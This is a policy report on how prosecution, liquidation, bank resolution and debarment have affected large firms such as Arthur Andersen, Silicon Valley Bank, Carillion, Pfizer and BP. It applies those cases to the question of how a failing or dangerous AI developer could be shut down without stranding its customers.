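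The collapse also made the market more concentrated. Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. A score above 1,800 counted as highly concentrated at the time, and GAO calculated 2,566 for auditing after Andersen's collapse. The Big Four audited companies that made 99% of all public company sales. GAO found no evidence that the increased concentration had yet harmed price competition. It could not establish how far prosecutors had consulted the Justice Department's antitrust division before they indicted Andersen.

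Five years later, GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) found that the market for auditing large companies was still concentrated, but it did not recommend immediate action. According to Treasury & Risk's *GAO Says Four Accounting Firms Is Enough* (2008), 82% of the large companies surveyed for the study said they could choose from at most three auditors, and about 60% considered competition insufficient.

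### What happened to the staff

The evidence on employees is much thinner. Mises Daily's *The Demise of Arthur Andersen*, a commentary from a free-market institute written while the firm was still looking for a buyer, reports that Andersen had laid off about 7,000 of its 26,000 employees. At that point only 143 of its 2,311 corporate clients had left. Andersen may have been cutting jobs in anticipation of further departures, but the client count also understates its lost income, because the biggest clients tended to leave first. In Kohlbeck's sample, 62% of clients with more than $5 billion in assets left early, compared with 24% of those with less than $100 million.

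Many of the remaining auditors moved to rival firms along with their clients. Of the 34 former Andersen clients in GAO's survey, half had hired the firm that their old lead partner joined. Kohlbeck and colleagues found that a firm was more likely to take over an Andersen office if it had already won a lot of that office's business, which suggests that the firm needed more staff to do the new work.

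Other parts of Andersen went to new owners. Deloitte took most of the tax practice, and KPMG took the consulting practice. Robert Half, a staffing company, bought the internal audit business and renamed it Protiviti. Former partners founded new firms, including Huron Consulting and a tax practice that adopted the Andersen name in 2014. These could be called successor entities, but none inherited Andersen's public audits.

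No one knows how many people lost their jobs for good. The layoffs reported in spring 2002 came before most of the office sales, and the rivals that bought the offices may later have hired some of the people laid off. Kohlbeck and colleagues could not follow individual employees, so they relied on office sales. The easiest careers to trace are those of partners who could bring clients to a new firm, and they are probably a poor guide to what happened to a receptionist or junior auditor laid off in April.

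### The reversal in 2005

On May 31, 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that the trial judge's instructions were faulty because they allowed the jury to convict Andersen without finding that anyone there knew they were doing wrong. eDiscovery Law's *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen's Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents* (2005) quotes the court's comment on "how little culpability the instructions required". The court did not find Andersen innocent, and prosecutors could have tried it again. They decided not to because so little of the firm remained.

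Even a faster appeal could not have saved the firm, because most of its clients had left before there was a verdict to appeal. By Blouin's count, 2% of the clients in the sample changed auditor before the indictment, and another 69% did so between the indictment and the conviction.

Courts normally protect a defendant from this by suspending the penalty during an appeal. In the North River case of 1890, the receiver could not sell the sugar company's property until the appeal was over. That property was a refinery, which would still be there after the appeal. Andersen's business depended on its clients and partners, and a judge could not have ordered the clients to stay or the partners to turn down offers from KPMG.

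An AI developer would have the same problem with its customers and staff, but a court could order it to keep its weights until the appeal was decided. Customers could also leave faster than Andersen's did, since they would not have to wait for the end of an annual audit. If a regulator announces in March that it may order a model's retirement in September, many customers will start moving in March. Any arrangements to protect them therefore need to be ready by the time of the announcement. A regulator that is unsure of its case can also do serious damage before anyone has tested that case.

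### The turn to deferred prosecution

People disagree about whether prosecutors should have charged Andersen. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, in its *Arthur Andersen, LLP v. United States*, objects that the case essentially drove the firm out of business over one in-house lawyer's edits to a single memo. *Indicting Corporations Revisited* calls the prosecution misguided, at least in retrospect, and argues that tough civil penalties against the part of a business that did wrong would harm far fewer innocent people. But *Arthur Andersen and the capital punishment debate* applies the usual arguments about the death penalty to the firm and concludes that it deserved its fate.

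Prosecutors have since relied much more on deferred prosecution agreements. They file a charge against the company but agree to drop it after a set period, often about three years, if the company meets conditions that usually include paying a penalty, cooperating with investigators and improving its internal controls. In a non-prosecution agreement, they do not file the charge. Either way there is no conviction, so a rule like the SEC's does not automatically apply, and customers have less reason to leave in advance. KPMG signed a deferred prosecution agreement in August 2005, three months after the Supreme Court's ruling. It admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters and paid $456 million, but it remained in business as one of the Big Four.

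Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* gives the critics' account of how this happened, which is that corporate defence lawyers repeated the story of Andersen's innocent employees until prosecutors became reluctant to charge companies. That is probably part of the explanation, but not all of it. The Justice Department had used such agreements since the early 1990s, and since 1999 it had instructed prosecutors in its guidelines to consider the harm to innocent people. The agreements also save prosecutors the cost and risk of a trial.

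The department signed 535 agreements of the two types between 1992 and mid-2019, according to *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a critical report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. Corporate convictions fell to 99 in 2018, the fewest since the government began counting them in 1996. The report also identified 38 repeat offenders, which accounted for 78 of the agreements. Of these companies, 24 received another agreement after an earlier one. A company that gets a second agreement after breaking the law again may well expect a third, although 25 of the 38 pleaded guilty to later crimes.

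### Was the fear justified?

Markoff (2013), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, made the first systematic study of what happened to convicted companies. Using law professor Brandon Garrett's public database of corporate convictions, Markoff found that no publicly traded company had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the figures from an earlier draft of the study. Of 51 convicted companies, 36 were still trading on the same stock exchange without a merger or change of name, and 11 had merged or been bought on good terms. The other four had failed, but for reasons Markoff judged unrelated to their convictions.

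Markoff concludes that prosecutors should convict more companies and reserve deferred prosecution for exceptional cases. Many of the convicted companies had agreed to compliance programmes as part of their guilty pleas, so prosecutors did not need deferred prosecution to get those reforms.

Markoff's result is hard to generalise because prosecutors chose which companies to convict. Suppose conviction would destroy 10 of every 100 companies, and prosecutors can recognise nine of those ten and offer them agreements instead. Only one of the remaining 91 would then fail if convicted. A sample of 51 convictions would more likely than not contain no failures, so conviction would appear harmless. If prosecutors had picked companies at random, the chance of seeing no failures would be about one in 200. Markoff's result therefore shows that conviction does not usually destroy the kind of company prosecutors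 are willing to convict, but it can't show what would have happened to the companies they spared.

The sample also leaves out firms like Andersen. Andersen was a partnership, so it would not have counted as a publicly traded company. A database of convictions would also omit a company that collapsed after an indictment but before a verdict, roughly as Andersen did. There may be very few such companies, but they are the relevant cases for the fear that an indictment can destroy a company.

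Markoff accepts part of this objection. According to Corporate Crime Reporter, the draft proposes that prosecutors ask whether a conviction would threaten a company's core business, and continue to use deferred prosecution where it would. An oil company convicted of pollution can still sell oil, but Andersen's core business was auditing public companies, which required the SEC's permission and investors' trust. The two sides therefore disagree more about how many other companies resemble Andersen than about Andersen itself.

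By this standard, an AI developer's position would depend on the offence. Customers would probably not stop using its model because of a conviction for tax fraud. A finding that the developer had lied about the model's safety would be much closer to Andersen's case, especially if its customers were hospitals or banks that had to justify their choice of model to their own regulators.

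## How can a failed company be closed without stopping its services?

A government can close a company and keep its services running if it takes control before customers and staff leave, and someone pays the bills until other suppliers take over. American bank regulators do this routinely, and the British government did it in 2018 with Carillion, a large contractor that served hospitals, schools and prisons. Ordinary liquidation is instead meant to raise as much money as possible for creditors.

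### Ordinary liquidation

In the United States, the petition that starts a chapter 7 liquidation triggers an automatic stay, which stops creditors from suing the company or seizing its property while a trustee sells the assets. Secured creditors, who have a claim on a particular asset such as a building, get the proceeds of that asset. The rest goes first to the costs of the liquidation, then to certain wages and taxes, then to ordinary creditors, and finally to shareholders. Each group is normally paid only after the group before it has been paid in full.

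Customers of a continuing service do badly because the trustee works for the creditors. The trustee keeps a contract if it is worth money to the creditors and otherwise rejects it. Rejection counts as a breach, so the customer can claim damages, but usually only as an ordinary creditor, who is among the last to be paid. Under chapter 7, most contracts lapse unless the trustee adopts them within 60 days, and the trustee needs the court's permission to run the business at all. Meanwhile, the customer generally can't cancel the contract just because the supplier is bankrupt.

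The rights of a failed AI developer's customers would depend on what they had bought. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a guide by the law firm Baker Donelson, explains that customers who license intellectual property can keep using it after a bankruptcy trustee rejects the contract, and that a licence to secret model weights probably qualifies. But customers who only send requests to the developer's API have no copy of the weights to keep using.

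Lawyers have also started to ask whether AI vendors count as utilities in bankruptcy (Law360, *If Your AI Vendor Goes Bankrupt*, 2026). Utility status would not help a bankrupt vendor's customers much, because the bankruptcy rule on utilities stops a supplier from cutting off a bankrupt customer but does not require a bankrupt supplier to keep serving anyone.

### Closing a bank over a weekend

American banks used to go through something like ordinary liquidation. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) recounts that in the decades before 1933, winding up a bank took about six years and depositors got back only part of their money. Knowing this, depositors rushed to withdraw at the first sign of trouble, much as Arthur Andersen's clients later rushed to leave. About 9,000 banks failed in four years.

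In 1933 Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and closes failed banks. More than 3,500 banks have failed since then. The FDIC now typically takes over a failed bank on a Friday evening and has it open again on Monday morning.

Regulators, not the bank or its creditors, start the process. The main legal trigger is a shortage of capital. If a bank's tangible equity (roughly its assets minus its debts, leaving out items such as goodwill) falls to 2% of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to close it or justify doing something else. They can also close a bank that cannot meet withdrawals. The agency that chartered the bank revokes its right to operate and appoints a receiver, with little court involvement at this stage. The receiver, almost always the FDIC, takes control of the whole business.

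The FDIC must then choose whichever method costs its insurance fund least. In 71% of failures since 1933, it has arranged for another bank to buy assets and take on deposits, and the failed bank's customers have become the buyer's. If no buyer is ready, the FDIC can charter a bridge bank, a temporary national bank that takes over the failed bank's contracts and keeps its branches and payments working while the FDIC looks for a buyer. If nobody makes an acceptable offer, the FDIC pays the insured depositors and sells the assets itself.

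Shareholders bear the first losses and usually lose everything. Creditors other than depositors come next. Depositors are insured up to $250,000, and for any amount above that they receive a share of whatever the assets raise. The insurance fund covers the insured depositors' losses, and other banks pay for the fund through regular premiums.

### Lehman Brothers and the living will

The FDIC had no power to take over the parent company of Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that filed for chapter 11 in September 2008, so the case went to a bankruptcy court, with related proceedings in dozens of countries. *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (Fleming and Sarkar, 2014) estimated that creditors had recovered about 28% of more than $300 billion in valid claims after five and a half years. Senior unsecured creditors of the parent company had received about 27%, compared with a historical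 average of over 55% for similar creditors. The estate was still paying out, so the final figures were higher.

Some of the loss arose because Lehman filed for bankruptcy abruptly, with almost no planning. Many trading partners ended their derivative contracts within weeks, as the law allowed, but settling the claims took years. Lehman had 209 registered subsidiaries, and sometimes neither the company nor its trading partners knew which one owed the money.

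Lehman's collapse is the standard example of a disorderly failure, but its American brokerage business continued because it had emergency money and a buyer. The Federal Reserve lent the brokerage enough to keep operating until the British bank Barclays bought most of its assets, and customers' accounts moved quickly to Barclays.

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It requires the largest financial companies to write resolution plans, known as living wills, showing how they could fail under the ordinary Bankruptcy Code without damaging the financial system. A company must describe its ownership structure, assets, debts and contracts, and identify which parts of the group have guaranteed other parts' debts. It must also explain how it protects its insured bank from risks elsewhere in the group. Lehman's managers and creditors had to work out much of this information after the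 failure.

The requirement originally covered bank groups with at least $50 billion in assets, but Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018. In July 2025, the eight largest and most complex American banks and 56 foreign banks filed plans, according to *Banking agencies release 'living wills' for largest banks* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly decide that a company's plan is not credible, the company must fix it. If it fails to, they can demand more capital or restrict its growth, and eventually order it to sell parts of the business. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five large banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. Four corrected the problems, but Wells Fargo did not, and in December the regulators barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies. They lifted the restrictions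 in April 2017, after the bank revised its plan again.

Dodd-Frank also gave the FDIC a backup power, called orderly liquidation authority, to take over a whole failing financial group with temporary public funding. The FDIC has never used it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The next serious test was the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023. SVB served technology start-ups, most of which kept far more than the insured limit of $250,000 in their accounts. Depositors withdrew about $42 billion in one day, and California's regulator closed the bank on Friday, March 10. The FDIC first said it would follow the ordinary rules. Depositors would have their insured money by Monday. For the uninsured part, they would get an advance payment within a week and a certificate for the rest. Under that plan, many start-ups would have been unable to pay their staff.

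On Sunday the government changed course, and the FDIC guaranteed every deposit at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had failed that weekend. It did so under an emergency provision called the systemic risk exception, which lets the FDIC ignore the least-cost rule if following it would threaten the financial system. According to GAO, the Treasury Secretary invoked the exception on the recommendation of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, in consultation with the President. The FDIC also moved SVB's deposits into a bridge bank.

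On March 27 First Citizens, a bank from North Carolina, took over the bridge bank's deposits and loans, and SVB's 17 branches opened as a division of First Citizens. Customers kept their accounts, cards and cheques. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *First Citizens Assumes All Deposits and Loans of Silicon Valley Bridge Bank*, First Citizens bought about $72 billion of assets at a discount of $16.5 billion, and the FDIC agreed to share losses on commercial loans. The FDIC kept about $90 billion in securities and other assets. It estimated that the failure would cost it $20 billion. S&P Global's *Deal for failed Silicon Valley carries record estimated cost to FDIC* (2023) identifies the deal as the most expensive assisted sale in the FDIC's history.

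The two failed banks together held about $231 billion in uninsured deposits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2024). The 2026 edition gives the FDIC's estimate that it absorbed $16.7 billion of losses that would otherwise have fallen on uninsured depositors, or about 7% of their money. For a start-up with wages due on the 15th, waiting for the other 93% might have done more damage than losing the 7%. The FDIC later recovered the cost of the guarantee through a special charge on other banks. SVB's shareholders and its parent company's bondholders got no protection.

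SVB's customers did much better than Lehman's creditors, but the procedure accounts for only part of the difference. Lehman was about three times SVB's size, traded complex derivatives worldwide, and failed when the whole financial system was in trouble. SVB mostly held loans and government-backed securities that another bank could value and buy.

SVB had filed a living will with the FDIC in 2022, under a separate FDIC rule, but regulators did not use it when the bank failed in March 2023. Zhang argues that during a panic, officials will avoid any procedure they have never tried, because a mistake could cause a recession. The events of 2023 fit this argument quite well. The FDIC relied on receivership and a bridge bank, which it already knew how to use, and Swiss regulators abandoned their plan for Credit Suisse that month and arranged a rescue. Zhang also objects that a living will prepares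 a bank for ordinary bankruptcy, which history shows is a bad way to close one, and that dealing with one firm at a time cannot calm a panic about all of them.

Zhang proposes extending the Dodd-Frank procedures to somewhat smaller institutions, so that regulators can practise when less is at stake. Others want banks to do less planning. In January 2026, Jonathan Gould, who heads the federal agency that charters national banks, proposed that large banks file living wills every five or ten years instead of every two or three (Roland, 2026, *US regulators should ease banks' 'living will' requirements, OCC's Gould says*). He also raised the possibility of ending the separate plans that banks file with the FDIC, the kind SVB had written (Hill, 2026, *OCC's Gould Takes Aim At Resolution Planning 'Industry'*).

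### Carillion

Carillion was a British construction and services company with about 18,200 employees in the UK and around 420 public contracts. It ran catering, cleaning and maintenance for hospitals, schools, prisons and military bases. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s handling of the collapse of Carillion* (2018) describes how the government prepared for the company's failure.

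The Cabinet Office, the department that manages the government's largest suppliers, began contingency planning after Carillion announced heavy losses in July 2017. It first had to compile a list of the government's contracts with the company. Some departments did not respond until a minister wrote to them in December. Of the 26 public bodies that sent in contingency plans, 16 left out the cost of their preferred option. In November the Cabinet Office proposed moving Carillion to its highest risk category, but the company replied that the rating might cause it to collapse, and officials backed down.

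In early January 2018 Carillion asked the government for £223 million in loans and deferred taxes. With the accounting firm PwC, officials made rough estimates of the cost of four options:

| Option | Estimated cost to the government | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Let Carillion go into insolvency without funding | £658 million to £678 million | Rejected as the most expensive |
| Fund a liquidator to keep services running | £314 million to £374 million | Chosen |
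| Lend Carillion money | £233 million to £267 million, plus the cost of any later failure | Rejected, because officials did not trust its business plan |
| Sell parts of the business first | Between a £49 million gain and a £51 million cost | Rejected, because finding buyers would take months |

Carillion entered compulsory liquidation on January 15. It had found no private insolvency practitioner willing to take the job without funding, so the High Court appointed the Official Receiver, an employee of the government's Insolvency Service, with PwC staff to help. The Cabinet Office provided £150 million, promised to pay the January wages and told staff to come to work as usual. Almost all public customers and 90% of private ones agreed to keep using Carillion, although many public bodies disputed a 20% premium on their bills.

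The Cabinet Office found almost no disruption to services, but construction went less well. Joint venture partners had to finish some projects, and work stopped on two large hospitals, in Liverpool and the West Midlands, while investors looked for new builders.

The liquidator finished transferring Carillion's contracts in August 2018. The government's notice, *Carillion contracts complete transfer* (2018), reports that 278 contracts went to new suppliers and 13,945 jobs were saved, or 76% of the workforce. It also reports that 2,787 people (15%) lost their jobs, and 1,272 found other work, retired or left for other reasons.

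Taxpayers paid less than officials had expected. In June 2018 the National Audit Office put the expected loss at £148 million. By May 2024 the Cabinet Office had recovered £115.25 million of its £150 million, leaving a cost of just under £35 million (Trendall, 2024, *Cabinet Office counts cost of UKCloud collapse*). That figure excludes the premium and what public bodies spent on replacing Carillion.

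Carillion's suppliers, lenders and pension scheme members also lost money. About 11,600 subcontractors who worked directly for the company were not paid for some of the work they did before the liquidation. The pension schemes went into a national compensation fund, which pays members who have not yet retired 90% of their pensions. The liquidation was still open in October 2026, when PwC's *Update on anticipated distributions* (2026) told shareholders to expect nothing. The liquidators also planned to ask a court for permission not to set aside money for the parent company's unsecured creditors, because distributing it would cost far more than it was worth.

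A smaller British case is closer to AI. UKCloud, which hosted computer systems for public bodies, went into compulsory liquidation in October 2022. The government again paid for the liquidator to keep the service going, this time providing £20 million, of which it had recovered £2.5 million by May 2024. But Trendall reports that within a week, customers learned that their hosting would cost more than seven times the contract price. One software firm that supplied the health service saw the increase as a serious risk to its own service. Although the data centres were still running, some customers may not have been able to afford them.

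### Which conditions does an AI developer meet?

Keeping services running in these cases depended on an authority that was ready to act, money to fund the business, willing buyers, operations that could be split up, and products that other suppliers could take over. A large AI developer has some of these, but not the first two.

| Condition | Silicon Valley Bank | Carillion | Large AI developer |
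|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared authority | The FDIC, after thousands of closures | The Official Receiver, after six months of patchy planning | No |
| Money | The insurance fund and an emergency guarantee | £150 million from the Cabinet Office | No |
| Willing buyer | First Citizens, after 17 days | Other contractors, one contract at a time | Probably, unless the model itself is the problem |
| Separable operations | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
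| Standardised products | Yes | Yes for cleaning and catering, less so for half-built hospitals | Only partly |

No American agency has a standing procedure for running a failed developer's models. Politico reported in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) that a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, and would make the companies build the technical means to do so. This would be a power to stop models, and an agency that wanted to keep one running for its customers would also need engineers, computing contracts and the right to use the weights.

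There is also no equivalent of the deposit insurance fund for AI developers. Carillion's services brought in about half of what the liquidation was expected to cost, and an AI developer's customers would likewise keep paying for a while. But *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali 2026) cites OpenAI's forecasts that it will spend more cash than it takes in until 2030. A liquidation might cost less than this suggests, because much of a developer's spending goes on training new models and expanding, which a liquidator could stop. Nobody outside the companies knows how much it would cost just to serve the existing models for six months.

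The most likely buyers would be rival developers and cloud companies, but they could be short of money when the failed developer is put up for sale. Ramzanali points out that the largest AI, cloud and chip companies own parts of one another, so trouble at one can spread quickly to the rest. A sale to a rival would also leave fewer AI suppliers, just as Andersen's collapse left fewer audit firms.

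The weights are the easiest part of the business to separate, and some developers already offer their models through other companies' clouds. But a working service also needs filters, monitoring, customer data and people who understand the system. In an article for bankruptcy lawyers, Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues (2026) describe AI systems as sets of interconnected assets and recommend examining how those assets depend on one another before a sale. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that OpenAI's assets are mostly intangible or consist of its staff's skills. The Official Receiver kept Carillion's staff by promising to pay their wages, but sought-after AI researchers would have better offers elsewhere.

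Banks differ from AI developers most in how standardised their products are. A dollar on deposit is worth the same at First Citizens as it was at SVB. Many models accept requests in similar formats, so connecting software to a new one can be quick, but a hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters would have to test the replacement before relying on it.

Another limit of resolution, which matters more for AI than for banks, is that it keeps the old service running under new control. This helps if a developer has run out of money or its managers have committed fraud. But if the authority is closing the developer because its model is dangerous, a bridge company that kept serving the model would leave the danger in place. Customers would have to switch to a different model, and the authority could make that easier only by giving them time and help.

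In that case, much depends on how customers have prepared. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) recommends that firms connect to models through an interface that lets them switch providers, and that they regularly practise working without AI. It warns that a manual fallback is useless if the firm no longer has staff who can do the work. This preparation costs money every year, so a firm that expects the government to rescue its supplier has less reason to pay for it.

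### Proposals for AI developers

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for bank-style living wills for AI developers. The closest proposals deal with the aftermath of a financial crash or with paying for damage.

Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI firms and wants Congress to prepare its response to an AI crash before one happens. Under the proposal, the government would turn data centres left idle by a crash into a public cloud and continue funding AI research that companies drop. Ramzanali also calls for utility-style regulation and a legal separation between companies that make models and companies that own data centres. The separation would follow the example of the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking.

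The separation could make a developer easier to close, because someone else would own the data centres it used and could keep running other models on them. But a developer separated from a large cloud company would lose that company's funding and might fail sooner. The public cloud would preserve the chips and buildings, but the service customers used would continue only if the government also acquired the weights and hired people to run them.

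New Consensus, an American policy group, proposes turning failed institutions that the economy depends on into public utilities. This would give them an owner if no private buyer came forward. But the government would have to run a business that needs constant investment to stay competitive, and it would also be regulating a model it owned.

AI Now Institute's *Make Clear There Will Be No Bailout for AI Firms That Fail* asks Congress to rule out a federal rescue in advance. Dodd-Frank's sponsors also promised an end to bailouts, and thirteen years later the government guaranteed uninsured deposits. Such a promise is easier to keep if customers can move to another provider, which is a reason to plan ahead as well as rule out a rescue.

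An article in Lawfare borrows more directly from deposit insurance. It proposes that if an AI company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest, in proportion to the risk each posed. Regulators could estimate that risk from measures such as computing power, model size and revenue. The money would go to victims, though, not toward keeping a service running for customers. All three measures also mainly reflect size, so a large, careful developer could have to pay more than a small, reckless one.

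A living will for an AI developer would face most of Zhang's objections, and some new ones. Developers replace their models so often that a plan filed every two years would describe products they no longer sold. A document listing where the weights were stored and who could run them would be valuable to thieves. There would also be no agency like the FDIC to carry out the plan.

A developer could keep an up-to-date list of the hospitals, banks and public agencies that depend on each model and give it to a regulator in confidence. This is the simplest part of a living will, and it may be worth having even if nobody agrees on the rest of the plan. Lehman's creditors spent years finding out which subsidiary owed them money, and the Cabinet Office needed months to find out what Carillion did for the government.

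## Do bans on contracts or products remove a supplier?

Debarment can ruin a small contractor, but it rarely removes a large supplier that the government needs. Pfizer, Purdue Pharma and BP kept selling to the US government or its health programmes after they or their affiliates admitted serious crimes. A government can ban a product instead of its maker. US orders against Kaspersky, Huawei, ZTE and TikTok had mixed results, which depended largely on how hard the product was to replace and whether the government was willing to enforce the order.

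### How American debarment works

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4* (2026), federal agencies may buy only from "responsible" contractors, and each agency's debarring official can exclude those that are not. The usual ground is a conviction or civil judgment for an offence such as fraud, bribery or tax evasion. Without a conviction or judgment, the official can still exclude a contractor if the evidence makes it more likely than not that the contractor seriously breached a contract, owes more than $10,000 in overdue federal tax, or knowingly failed to report fraud. The official can also act on any other cause serious enough to affect whether the contractor is responsible now.

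The official starts by sending a notice of proposed debarment, which immediately makes the contractor ineligible for new contracts. The contractor then has 30 days to respond. In urgent cases the official can suspend a contractor during an investigation or trial, and an indictment is enough evidence to do so. In March 2002 the government suspended Arthur Andersen from new contracts the day after prosecutors made its indictment public.

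Debarment applies across the whole executive branch and generally lasts no more than three years. The debarring official can extend it to protect the government, but not solely on the facts that justified the original debarment.

The rules leave the government several ways to keep buying what it needs. Agencies may continue existing contracts, although they generally can't extend them or add new work. An agency head can make an exception by stating a "compelling reason" in writing. The debarring official can also limit a debarment to one division or one type of product, or drop the case if the contractor shows that it has reformed, for example by dismissing the people responsible, repaying the money and improving internal controls. The two sides often settle with an administrative agreement, which may require an outside monitor.

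Successor companies are more restricted than they were in the 1890s. If a business is set up after a debarment with similar owners, managers or key employees, the regulation treats it as an affiliate, and the official can debar it too after naming it and giving it a chance to respond. However, the subcontracting rules still let government contractors buy commercial off-the-shelf products from a debarred company. A debarred AI developer could argue that its standard model is such a product, and continue to reach government users through other firms' software.

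The regulation allows debarment only for the government's protection and "not for purposes of punishment". The test is therefore whether a contractor is trustworthy today, and a company with a terrible record can avoid debarment if it has changed enough.

### Health programmes and development banks

Congress has also written exclusions into statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* explains that these are often mandatory, that Congress intends them as punishment, and that agencies generally cannot waive them.

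Exclusion from federal health programmes is the most powerful example. The Department of Health and Human Services must exclude anyone convicted of defrauding Medicare, Medicaid or similar programmes for at least five years after a first conviction, at least ten after a second, and permanently after a third. The programmes then stop paying for anything the excluded party supplies, including drugs that doctors prescribe. Waivers are narrow and mainly protect communities with only one doctor or one provider of an essential service. For a drug company, exclusion is much worse than debarment because it ends existing sales as well as new contracts.

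The World Bank runs its own sanctions system for the projects it finances. Its *Sanctions System Data Companion* lists 28 firms and individuals debarred in the year to June 2025, for minimum periods ranging from 15 months to almost five and a half years. Each can return only after its minimum period ends and it has met conditions, typically by setting up a compliance programme. According to Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026), the bank is putting more emphasis on rehabilitation.

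Under a 2010 agreement, the World Bank and four regional development banks enforce one another's debarments. This makes it much harder for a supplier to escape a debarment by moving to another region. In the year to June 2025, the World Bank adopted 20 debarments from other banks, including the Inter-American Development Bank's 11-year exclusion of Telconet, an Ecuadorian telecoms company, for corruption. The World Bank can also extend a sanction to a supplier's successor, which may contest it before the bank's Sanctions Board.

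Even there, a settlement can spare a company from exclusion. The Indian consulting unit of IQVIA, a multinational health data company, received a "conditional non-debarment" for fraud. It paid $200,000 and could keep bidding for 18 months while it met the bank's conditions.

### Who gets debarred?

The Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee, which coordinates the American system, counted 423 suspensions, 1,165 proposed debarments and 1,009 debarments in fiscal year 2023. The committee counts actions rather than companies, so a contractor that an agency suspended, proposed for debarment and then debarred in the same year appears three times. The figures also include many individuals and leave out exclusions that statutes require. Agencies signed only 47 administrative agreements that year.

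Robbins and Nguyen (2025), both former debarring officials, instead count each excluded party once in *Suspension And Debarment*, using the government's public database. They found 258 exclusions in fiscal year 2025 at a group of agencies that does not include the Department of Homeland Security. That was the lowest number in the study's ten years, down from 415 a year earlier, according to *Suspension And Debarment*, a summary from Robbins's law firm, Jenner & Block. Ouellette (2026), in *Avoiding Suspension and Debarment*, divides the 2025 total into 135 individuals, 78 firms and 45 "special entities", a leftover category in the database.

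Most of the excluded American firms are small. Robbins and Nguyen generally count a business as small if it has fewer than 100 employees or revenue below $10 million, and they found that agencies exclude small firms far more often than large ones. There are many more small firms to exclude, so this doesn't prove that officials favour large companies. But large companies can afford lawyers who approach the debarring official early, and Robbins and Nguyen describe a shift towards settling cases before any exclusion. Many of the excluded individuals, by contrast, have already been through a criminal trial. The committee's report mentions people who asked for more time to respond because the authorities were moving them between prisons.

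Some agencies have recently used exclusion on a much larger scale. The Small Business Administration suspended nearly 7,000 borrowers in Minnesota at the end of 2025, and a few weeks later suspended more than 1,000 firms in a contracting programme for disadvantaged small businesses (McAdams, Elling and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Procurement-Based Suspension and Debarment in Federal Contracting*). By July 2026 it had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers over suspected pandemic fraud (Smith, 2026, *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud*). Most of those suspended were borrowers from a government programme, not suppliers, so we can infer little about contractors from these numbers.

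Debarment can also become political. In Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies continues to test the suspension and debarment system* (2026), Robbins says the case of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, "gets complicated when the president weighs in with an apparent conclusion". A debarring official is supposed to decide from the evidence whether the government needs protection. If the president has already announced a conclusion, the contractor can argue in court that the official didn't really make the decision.

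### How large suppliers kept selling

In September 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion, then the largest health care fraud settlement in American history, mostly over the illegal promotion of its painkiller Bextra. A felony conviction would have threatened Pfizer's access to Medicare and Medicaid, but the company that pleaded guilty was Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc., a subsidiary several layers below the parent. It was a shell company created in 2007, when Pfizer used it to plead guilty in a kickback case, and it had never sold any drugs. The government excluded the shell from those programs, and Pfizer's medicines stayed on the market.

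Purdue had used a similar arrangement in 2007. The Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to a felony for misleading doctors about the addictiveness of the opioid OxyContin, and the government excluded the company from federal health programmes for 25 years. Prosecutors agreed not to charge Purdue Pharma, an affiliate that made and sold the drug, and those programmes continued to pay for patients' OxyContin prescriptions.

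The government was tougher on three Purdue executives. They pleaded guilty to misdemeanours as the responsible managers, without admitting that they knew of the fraud. The department excluded them, eventually setting the term at 12 years. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the department had the power to exclude them but had not properly justified the length. Individual penalties are harder to avoid because an executive can't pass an exclusion to a subsidiary.

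BP lost new business for a time. In November 2012 it agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter and other crimes over the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 people. Two weeks later the Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP and many of its affiliates from new federal contracts. BP kept its existing contracts and its oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico. It sued over the suspension in 2013, and the two sides settled in March 2014 with a five-year agreement on safety, ethics and outside auditing. Six days after the suspension ended, BP bid successfully for new leases in the Gulf.

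If debarment exists only to protect the buyer, it worked reasonably well in BP's case. The government gave BP no new work until the company accepted closer supervision, and fuel deliveries under existing contracts continued. BP also paid billions in criminal penalties. Critics who want debarment to punish will see fifteen months as very little for 11 deaths, but courts are better placed than purchasing officials to decide what a crime deserves.

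The Pfizer and Purdue pleas are harder to defend, because excluding a company with no products did not protect patients. Any protection had to come from the integrity agreements that Pfizer and Purdue Pharma signed, which required compliance programmes and outside review. These agreements had a poor record. Pfizer's staff were promoting Bextra illegally in 2004 while the company was settling a similar case over another drug, Neurontin. In 2020 Purdue Pharma itself pleaded guilty to federal crimes, including a conspiracy that had begun in the same month as the 2007 plea.

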